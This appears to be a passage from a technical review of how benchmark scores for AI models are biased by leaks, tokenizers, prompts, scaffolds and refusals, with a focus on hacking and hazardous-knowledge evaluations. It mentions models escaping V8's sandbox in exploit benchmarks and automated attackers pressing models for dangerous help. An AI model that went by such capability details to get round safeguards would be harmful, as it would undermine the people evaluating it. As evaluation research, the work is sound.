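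| Practice on the same kind of task | Controlled experiments | Every item in the practised format |
| Uneven topic coverage | Comparisons of existing families | Whole subjects |
| Tokenizer | Controlled experiments on small models | Items with unusual characters, spelling or notation |
| Language of the test | The same models tested in several languages | Single items |
| Preference for an answer option | Comparisons of existing models | Items with the same correct option |
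| Prompt | One model run with and without a prompt | Three mathematics benchmarks |
| Reasoning budget | Inference only | Probably long tasks |
| Scaffold | Leaderboard data | Overall scores; nobody has measured single items |

### Leaked test items

A model may reproduce a leaked answer without being able to work it out. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much leaked answers help by writing 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task offered four values for a missing part of a program, and only an arbitrary private record showed which one was right. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. One adapter saw the records for half of the tasks and the other saw the rest, so every task could be compared between an adapter that had seen its record and one that had not.

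Without the record in training, the models chose correctly about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing among four options. Singh repeated each record 32 times in training, but this raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, or about 0.2 to 0.5 logits. The gain was nearly the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the data structure or programming interface.

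Mistral 7B gained more than Gemma 4 31B on the Python tasks and less on the database tasks. Singh used different adapter strengths and, in one case, a different amount of randomness, so these results do not show that some families benefit more from leaks.

Singh's answers were arbitrary, so learning one could not help with another, but real test items often share a style or a solution method. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the half used for training and by 6.5 points on the other half. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, it rose by about 20 points on both.

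These results suggest that DIF tests within a single benchmark can miss a leak, because they compare questions with each other. The more a leak helps with the questions that weren't copied, the harder it is to detect. After matching on total score, a test would count ZebraLogic's average gain of 9 points as ability, and the copied puzzles would look only about 2.5 points easier than expected. On MuSR, it would count the whole gain as ability, so the copied questions would show no DIF.

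A comparison with other benchmarks is more likely to detect the leak, because most of the gains did not carry over to related tests. The evidence is weakest for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test, so an effect in either direction would have been hard to see.

Training data can raise a model's test scores without containing exact copies of the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on data containing "semantic duplicates", which pose the same underlying problem as a test question in different words. When 4 in 10,000 training items were semantic duplicates, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, the models' scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions with no duplicate in the training set. Developers' usual filters would miss most semantic duplicates. The best filter removed only 6.5% of those the researchers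 had found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

The same amount of leakage can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a Qwen model whose fine-tuning data included three copies of each of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a model trained on clean data, but the gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another, where the clean model already scored 77.5%.

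The effect of leaks early in training can also fade. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), questions repeated 144 times still had a significant effect after a long period of further training, but questions repeated some smaller numbers of times did not. Finding a test item in one developer's training data therefore does not by itself show that the item was easier for that developer's models.

Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, so they compare scores on public and private tests. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and considers uncontaminated. The table uses CAISI's results to calculate how far GLM-5.2 is behind three American models on CAISI's non-public PortBench and the public SWE-Bench Verified.

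| Model | PortBench (non-public) | Lead over GLM-5.2, in logits | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Lead over GLM-5.2, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | – | 75.3% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 0.8 | 87.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 1.6 | 81.0% | 0.3 |
| Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 1.7 | 89.6% | 1.0 |

The difference between GLM-5.2's public and private results is weak evidence of contamination. If leaked solutions had helped GLM-5.2 more than its three rivals on the public benchmark, it should be closer to all of them there than on the private one. It is much closer to GPT-5.5, but no closer to Opus 4.8. The conversion to logits is rough because both scores are percentages of test cases passed. The two benchmarks also test different skills, since one involves translating programs into another language and the other fixing reported faults.

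### Practice on the same kind of task

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without leaking any of its questions, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as misconduct. They compared 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its training compute, they fitted

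accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + gN.

Here r is the score expected from guessing, C is the compute used in training, and c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so g is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps between newer and older models shrank to about half a point and were no longer significant. In a second experiment, they gave the extra training only to older models and compared them with copies that had not received it. The resulting gaps were 9 and 22 points, similar to the original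 gaps between newer and older models.

On MMLU, the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed this by changing the question format. In the completion format, the evaluator does not list the options, and the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. ARC contains school science questions.

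| Benchmark | Completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 1 | 7 | under 1 |
| ARC | under 1 | 12 | about 1 |
| HellaSwag | about 1 | 11 | about 1 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column are significant. At success rates near 50%, a 12-point gap is about half a logit. If a test mixed the two formats, the multiple-choice questions would show DIF in favour of the newer models, but if it used only multiple choice, the same advantage would look like higher ability.

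The mathematics result is harder to interpret. The older models may have caught up because they learned mathematics from the 600,000 problems, in which case the newer models' original advantage was a real difference in skill. Similarly, if one developer trained its models on thousands of hacking challenges, the practice could teach them the conventions of the challenges or make them better at hacking.

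Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared three model families. Before the extra practice, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored close to chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute at about the same rate, and none was clearly better. Qwen's developer had included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's training data probably contained little material resembling the tests. This is unusually direct evidence that a cause isolated by experiment also explains a difference between real families, although these models are now several generations old.

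*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result with a method that needs almost no practice data. Each model trained first on one example from the benchmark, then on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the models' rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, were quite different. Afterwards they were much closer, as expected if familiarity with the task type had caused some of the disagreement.

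### Uneven topic coverage

A family may also do better on some subjects because its training data covered them more thoroughly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that fine-tuning models on different data undermines invariance between them. They point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry. Since the test has 14,042 questions in all, fine-tuning a model to score 10 points higher in law raises its overall score by about 1.3 points, while the same gain in chemistry raises it by only 0.2. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should indicate general intelligence better than chemistry does, and find it absurd to say that legal training makes a model more intelligent.

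Sühr and colleagues show, by argument rather than experiment, that an MMLU score cannot be read as a measure of one general ability if developers train for different subjects. This matters less to someone who wants to know how well models answer a particular mixture of exam questions, and they accept using benchmarks to rank models in that way.

The evidence that real families differ in this respect comes from comparing models grouped by family label. Zheng and Yang found that families' strengths in particular subjects usually reappeared in a separate set of models, but when they audited question features, they found none that reliably marked high-DIF items. Uneven training data would explain the subject pattern, but so would differences in post-training or data filtering.

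One of Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggests that training on similar topics is not enough by itself to make a task easier. When they trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR's questions, its accuracy barely changed. But MuSR provides the facts needed for each answer and tests reasoning about them. Topic coverage might matter more for tasks that depend on background knowledge, such as ExploitBench's attacks on V8. To isolate the effect of topic coverage, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on data that differed only in how much of it covered one topic.

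### Tokenizers

A model can process a word or symbol more easily if the model's tokenizer cuts it into familiar pieces. The tokenizer of Google's T5 model could not represent curly braces, which made T5 poorly suited to many programming languages. Small errors can also change the pieces completely. When a space is misplaced in the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), Llama 3.2's tokenizer cuts the phrase into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*.

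Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, isolated the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models that differed only in this component. The models had the same architecture, starting values and sources of training data. Altıntaş and colleagues tested them on simple questions that most of the models could answer, and on altered versions with the same meaning. They measured the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

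loss = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) / accuracy on originals.

| Change to the question | Smallest loss | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative Unicode characters | 11% (XGLM) | 53% | 61% (Comma, mBERT) |
| Optional accents, in languages other than English | 33% (TokenMonster) | 44% | 55% (Llama 3.2) |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 10% (TokenMonster) | 28% | 43% (Tekken) |
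| LaTeX formulas | 14% (mBERT) | 22% | 29% (XGLM) |
| Spelling and grammar errors in English | 4% (ByT5) | 11% | 18% (Tekken) |

XGLM's tokenizer replaces decorative characters with ordinary ones before the model processes the text, which explains its small loss in the first row. If two models each answer 80% of the plain questions correctly, and one loses 11% of its accuracy on the decorated versions while the other loses 57%, as the Gemma 2 version did, they score 71% and 34%. This gap is about 1.5 logits, large enough to show up as DIF in a test with a few such items.

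The tokenizer that performed best on decorative characters performed worst on LaTeX. One would expect this pattern from DIF rather than from a difference in general ability. It also supports Stanford's example of DIF on items with LaTeX, although the LaTeX and science rows are based on altered versions of only 64 questions.

The models had about a billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. Size seems to matter little for these losses. Llama-type models trained in the same way with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average losses of 26%, 26% and 22%. Altıntaş and colleagues gave each model the same number of tokens, so models with more efficient tokenizers were trained on more text, from about 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 471 for Gemma 2. A check with four models trained on equal amounts of text indicated that the amount of text did not explain the differences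 in robustness.

On ordinary text, tokenizers have a smaller average effect. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, ran the same 14 models on standard benchmarks in five languages. Overall performance differed by 4.5 points between the best and worst tokenizers, but scores on an analogy benchmark ranged from 36% to 82%. Some of the variation may come from model size, because a larger vocabulary adds parameters and the models ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. In a separate set of 45 models trained only on English, changing the tokenizer alone shifted average performance by up to 5.0 points and scores on single benchmarks by up to 28 points.

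Lopardo and colleagues also tested whether 29 properties of tokenizers, such as how well they compress text, could predict these differences. None did so consistently across models, tasks and languages. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate a correction for a family from a description of its tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues left out programming because models of this size performed too inconsistently on it, so the experiments also don't show how much tokenizers matter for hacking tasks.

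### The language of the test

Translating a test can make some questions harder or easier relative to the rest. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026) measured this with 102 models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on a seven-language version of MMLU. The analysis used the Rasch model, with the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages as anchors. After correction for multiple testing, an average of 48.3% of non-anchor items on MGSM and 31.8% on MMLU showed DIF relative to English. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU.

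Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). Difficulty varied less across languages for science and medicine than for MMLU's other subjects. These patterns suggest that the wording of a translation matters more when the content is tied to a culture or the language is distant from English. Poor translations of individual items could also produce these patterns.

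This analysis compares languages, not model families. The same models answered the questions in every language, so the figures do not show that any question is harder for Qwen models than for equally able Llama models. They would be relevant to families only if translation changed an item's difficulty more for one family than for another, for example because one developer had trained on much more Swahili text. The analysis did not test this, and its models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The percentages therefore should not be used to estimate how many items in an English hacking test favour one developer's models.

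### Answer options, prompts and reasoning budget

Post-training can give a model habits that affect its score regardless of what it knows. For example, a model that tends to choose option A does better on questions whose correct answer is A and worse on the others. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this preference is particularly strong in smaller models. Because it makes some items easier and others harder, it may have little effect on the total score if the correct answers are spread evenly over the options. Singh kept it from affecting the leak experiment by rotating the order of the options.

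The two Mistral variants in Luo and colleagues' study shared a base model but preferred different options. Later training is the likely cause, but nobody tested this by changing one training stage at a time. Refusals, which also result from post-training, matter mainly for hazardous tasks.

A prompt's effect is easier to isolate, as in CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2. The Z.ai prompt that changed the results there asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order, and contains no mathematics.

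With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged about 97% on the three mathematics benchmarks. If the 5% to 10% drop without it means percentage points, an IRT model fitted to these benchmarks alone would estimate GLM-5.2's ability as 1.1 to 1.7 logits lower. The shift is so large because a model that solves almost every problem has so few failures that even a small number of badly formatted answers multiplies them. CAISI did not publish results by question, so the lost points may come from a few problems or many.

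This comparison shows that the prompt affected GLM-5.2, but not that it affected model families differently. If the prompt helped every developer's models equally, leaving it out would make the benchmarks harder without favouring any family. To test for a difference, CAISI would have to run the other models with and without the prompt too.

A limit on the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning could also affect families differently. It would probably lower scores most on long tasks, and more for models that write long solutions than for equally able models that write short ones. CAISI avoided an artificially low limit for GLM-5.2 by using the model's maximum thinking setting. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Because all three differ at once, these scores don't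 show how much the reasoning budget contributes.

### Scaffolds

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used leaderboard results to estimate how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, with an extension of the Rasch model:

log odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task.

The pair term is what remains after accounting for the usual effects of the model and the scaffold. It is positive if the two work unusually well together. The table shows how much of the variation in ability comes from each term. A "crossed" set includes only models run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds run with at least two models.

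| Results used | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% in the first row is unreliable. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data cannot separate the two effects for most runs. The crossed set avoids this problem but is small, and its 95% interval for the scaffold share runs from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, has better data because many of its models ran in several scaffolds.

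Scaffold effects can account for a small share of the variation and still be large compared with the differences between leading models. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation of the scaffold effects was about 0.47 logits, or 82 points on CAISI's scale. An evaluator can remove this source of difference by running every model in the same scaffold, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The model-scaffold pair effects would remain. Their standard deviation was 0.31 logits, so the gap between two models in a shared scaffold would typically be off by 0.31 × √2 ≈ 0.44 logits, or about 76 points. That figure probably overstates how much particular models suit particular scaffolds, because the pair term also includes chance variation and unrecorded changes in scaffold versions.

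On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM. GPT-4o scored 26% in the same scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. But when Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps.

Bulut warns that none of these effects is causal, because the teams that submit results choose models and scaffolds together. The formula also assumes that a scaffold helps by the same number of logits on every task. But a scaffold that handles long tasks well could make only those tasks easier, and perhaps only for models its developer had tuned it for. Bulut did not test for this kind of DIF, but both leaderboards have task-level results that would allow a first attempt.

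## What is known about hazardous tasks in particular?

A model may refuse a hazardous task that it could solve, which creates a source of DIF that most general benchmarks lack. Many evaluators score a refusal as a failure, so the item measures willingness as well as capability. Two equally capable models then get different results if their developers trained them to refuse different things.

### Refusals scored as failures

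Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight models on 20 web-hacking tasks. They measured skill with the vulnerable pages at an address on the tester's own computer, and refusals with the same pages at what looked like a real organisation's address. Refusal rates ranged from 3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex. A model's combined score is its solve rate multiplied by the share of tasks it did not refuse. The table shows three of the models, with solve rates calculated from the other two columns.

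| Model | Tasks refused | Solve rate without refusals | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | about 85% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | about 80% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | about 87% | 13% |

The three models are about equally skilled, but an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would place Opus 4.5 almost three logits below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Gemini models also differ widely, so knowing who developed a model gives only a rough idea of how often it refuses.

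Refusals do not make every task harder by the same amount. If a model refuses with probability r, whatever the task's difficulty, its chance of success under the Rasch model becomes

P = (1 − r) × σ(θ − b).

The table shows the effect of refusing 30% of the time.

| Chance of success if the model always tries | Chance with refusals | Apparent extra difficulty, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.4 |
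| 50% | 35% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 63% | 1.7 |

The DIF is non-uniform and is largest on tasks that are easy for the model. If an analyst matched families on total score, the easy tasks would look harder for the family that refuses more, and the hard tasks could seem to favour it.

Refusals can also cluster on one kind of task. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused its short hacking tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Retrying the refused tasks a few times solved the problem. Retrying works only if the model sometimes accepts the task. For example, a model that refuses a task 30% of the time will refuse three independent attempts in a row only about 3% of the time.

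A general reluctance is harder to detect than a selective one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of 192 models, includes an experiment on HarmBench's harmful requests. The researchers used system prompts that instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout, only for one category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase. They then checked whether each model's pattern of responses was plausible for its estimated ability. At a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary models, this check caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of those with caution throughout, even though general caution shifted the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits. Similarly, a reluctance that made every hacking task somewhat harder would look like lower skill.

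### Safeguards in the official tests

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers two kinds of safeguards. System-level safeguards are separate components, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Model-level safeguards are refusals that a developer trains into the model. In the capability tests, CAISI ran the three American models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) without their system-level safeguards. All models, including GLM-5.2, kept their model-level safeguards.

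These settings remove one source of unequal willingness but leave any difference that comes from training. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's results much, at least on exploit development. It never refused in a separate test on 10 ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns, although it refused most of CAISI's 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose. So for GLM-5.2, refusals of openly malicious requests are a poor predictor of refusals during hacking tasks.

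CAISI ran the same refusal test on American models with their system-level safeguards on, so the results do not show how often the versions in the capability tests refused. UK AISI and CAISI also turned off system-level safeguards for the closed American models in their comparison with Kimi K3. They report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

### Two hacking benchmarks that disagree

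CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show a possible family difference in hacking skill. Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but slightly behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond. For ExploitBench, CAISI reports the share of milestones a model reaches, out of up to 16 for each of 41 vulnerabilities in V8. The milestones range from running the faulty code to executing code of an attacker's choice. Challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond are scored only as solved or unsolved.

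The table compares each model with GPT-5.5 in log-odds. The last column is the gap on ExploitBench minus the gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, calculated from unrounded values.

| Model | ExploitBench | Gap to GPT-5.5, in logits | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Gap to GPT-5.5, in logits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | +0.67 | 65.6% | −0.23 | 0.89 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | −0.11 | 48.4% | −0.94 | 0.83 |
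| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | −0.92 | 39.3% | −1.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 0 |

Relative to GPT-5.5, both Anthropic models do 0.8 to 0.9 logits better on ExploitBench than on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and GLM-5.2 does about 0.4 logits better. These differences, shown in the last column, would be close to zero if both benchmarks measured one ability on the same logit scale. This suggests an interaction between model and benchmark.

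CAISI's published errors imply a standard error of about 0.19 for each of these differences, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the Anthropic results, but GLM-5.2's difference is only two standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because CAISI's error of about one point on ExploitBench seems too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of vulnerabilities. If a model's scores on single vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing 41 of them would alone add an error of about three points.

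The two Anthropic models have similar profiles, since Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by about the same amount on ExploitBench (0.78 logits) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (0.71 logits). Family DIF would produce this pattern, but these are the only two models in the table that share a developer, so the table can't show whether other OpenAI models resemble GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 may be the unusual model. Because it is the zero point, anything unusual about it affects all the other rows. If the zero point is instead the average of the four models, GPT-5.5 leans toward CTF-Archive-Diamond by 0.52 logits and GLM-5.2 by 0.14, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 lean toward ExploitBench by 0.37 and 0.30. The scores fit equally well with either zero point.

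A single ability could also produce much of this pattern because the scoring rules differ. Mythos Preview trails GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond by only about 1.3 standard errors, so their true performance there may be equal. Seven of ExploitBench's 16 milestones require getting past V8's sandbox, which confines the damage from faulty code. In the main runs of *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which gave models no coaching, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 on two, and the other seven models on none. A model just able enough to get past the sandbox could gain many milestones at once, and its lead on ExploitBench would then exaggerate its lead in ability.

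CAISI also set different kinds of limits on effort, allowing 300 messages per task on ExploitBench but a budget of one million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Lee and Brumley found that output per turn varied about threefold between models. Compared with a message limit, a token limit therefore favors models that work in many small steps over models that write a lot in each message.

Refusals are another possible cause, since GPT-5.5 still had its model-level safeguards. An attack on a browser engine may trigger more refusals than a training challenge because it looks more dangerous. But refusals could explain the whole difference from the Anthropic models only if GPT-5.5 refused about a third of its ExploitBench runs at the outset and the Anthropic models refused none. Refusals on that scale would be easy to notice in the transcripts.

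### Coaching that helps one model and hurts another

Lee and Brumley provide more direct evidence that a test's setup can favour one developer's model. They ran ExploitBench with and without automatic coaching, which reminds a model to submit its work, tells it when the turn limit is near and asks it to continue if it stops early. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each model exploited far enough to control memory inside the sandbox in at least one of three runs.

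| Model | Without coaching | With coaching | Change, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 41 | 22 of 41 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 | −1.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 of 41 | 37 of 41 | +0.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 of 41 | 12 of 41 | 0 |

By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.3 logits ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching and 1.6 logits behind with it. Some of Gemini's loss came from connection failures to Google's model, which ended runs early and were about three times as many in coached runs. The change from 35 to 37 for Mythos Preview could easily be chance.

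CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench with this coaching. The coaching helped GPT-5.5 at this stage of exploitation, so it probably does not explain why GPT-5.5 did relatively badly there in CAISI's table. Without coaching, GPT-5.5's relative advantage on CTF-Archive-Diamond might have been larger. The effect also seems to depend on the model rather than the developer, because Lee and Brumley tested four Anthropic models but only one from each of the other five companies.

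Small changes in setup can affect even a single model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month, a difference of about 0.15 logits.

### Short tasks and simulated networks

UK AISI's tests suggest another interaction. Its short "narrow tasks" each test a particular skill, such as web exploitation or cryptography, while its simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. The table shows which Anthropic model each open-weight model resembled.

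| Model | Short tasks | Simulated corporate network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open-weight models do worse relative to Anthropic's models on the network than on the short tasks. A second ability, such as keeping to a long plan, could explain this. The setup could also explain it, because UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks and 100 million on the network.

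A model has to complete the network's 32 steps in order, so they are not independent items. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If step 12 were unusually hard for Z.ai's models, GLM-5.2 would lose that step and the 20 after it. One step with DIF could therefore account for the whole difference between the two models, and an IRT model that treated the steps as independent would count that one difficulty 21 times.

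The short tasks have become too easy to reveal differences between families of frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives results for the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. On the simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. AISI had only two simulated networks then, so it could not check whether a pattern on one held across many.

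### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Knowledge tests have far more items. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the biological and chemical knowledge of 12 commercial models from 3,773 four-option questions. It used the Rasch model with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and calculated each question's difficulty from the pooled success rate of all 12 models. The method therefore gives each question the same difficulty for Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi models. Leaving out one model at a time barely changed the ranking, but, as with the MMLU-Pro data, that does not test invariance.

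Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover the science behind them. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the full set, while DeepSeek V4 Pro led on the 304. Its lead was 1.3 percentage points, well within the standard error of 2.6, so it is not evidence of DIF. The rankings of all 12 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93.

Comparing each model's ability in the two subjects gives more suggestive evidence of a family difference. All three DeepSeek models had higher estimated ability in biology than in chemistry, while three of the four Claude models had higher estimated ability in chemistry. With so few models, randomly shuffling the family labels would produce a split at least this strong, in the same direction, about one time in nine.

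Safeguards can also affect a knowledge score. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer, whether the model gave no response or a filter removed it. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly, but a filter blocks 10% of its replies at random. Its score would fall to 72%, and its estimated ability would be about half a logit too low.

A model's knowledge is not a reliable measure of its safeguards, or the reverse. Jin and colleagues also had an automated attacker press the models for dangerous help over five rounds of conversation. Average defence scores ranged from 60.2 out of 100 for DeepSeek V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, and models with comparable knowledge had markedly different scores. When two models are equally knowledgeable, a question that depends on both knowledge and willingness to help will therefore tend to be harder for the more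 guarded one.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each question based on a model's earlier answers, so different models answer different questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six safety benchmarks. One was the biology part of WMDP, with 1,273 questions on knowledge related to bioweapons and results from 29 models. As in Ai2's analysis, a correct answer counted as unsafe.

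At each step, the method picks the question with the highest information,

a² × P(1 − P),

which favours questions that discriminate sharply and that the model has about an even chance of passing. With 78 WMDP questions, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on the full test. A random set of the same size reached 0.86.

Using fewer questions makes the test more sensitive to DIF. As with any subset of tasks, the error in the ability estimate is a weighted average of the family's shifts. In the two-parameter model, each question's weight is its information, which adaptive testing maximises, so the method selects the questions whose DIF would most distort the estimate. If two of ten equally informative questions were one logit easier for a family because of a leak, the estimate would move by 0.2 logits. On the full test, those two questions would hardly matter.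 Tests this short are realistic, since *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to approximate the scores on several benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the difficulties and discriminations are specific to the models used to estimate them. They checked the method on ten randomly chosen models left out of the estimation. Other models from the same developers could remain in the estimation sample, so this check does not show that the method would rank a new developer's models correctly.

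### What safety benchmarks can reveal

The largest psychometric study of safety tests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), concerns behaviour rather than hazardous skill. It analysed eight benchmarks on refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. A refusal counts as success for most of the harmful requests, so a model that could build a working exploit would get the same score as one that couldn't if both refused.

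Three factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, compared with 47% for a single factor. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Two benchmarks of harmful requests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, on which models succeed by answering.

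The study also shows that item estimates can be unstable, even with many models. The researchers split the models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. Without regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates toward more typical values, these items kept on average 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Regularisation raised the figures to 68% and 76%. A test for non-uniform DIF needs separate discrimination estimates for each family, which would be even less reliable.

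Correcting a hacking test for a model's general tendency to refuse may not be useful either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Rankings were consistent across benchmarks of the same capability, but correlations between different refusal benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. An evaluator who used refusals on another test to adjust hacking results could easily adjust them wrongly.

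Stewart and colleagues' October 2026 analysis of HarmBench comes closest to a DIF test by developer on hazardous content. They compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within three bands of overall refusal, using the Mantel–Haenszel test. To limit false positives, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of the largest values in those simulations.

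| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal across all 398 items | 13 | 17 |
| Refusal within three types of request | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal within seven areas of harm | 2 | 5 |

When Stewart and colleagues matched within areas of harm, the two requests still flagged by the Mantel–Haenszel test and four of the five flagged by logistic regression were among the 67 about cybercrime. No flagged request was among the 56 about chemical or biological harm.

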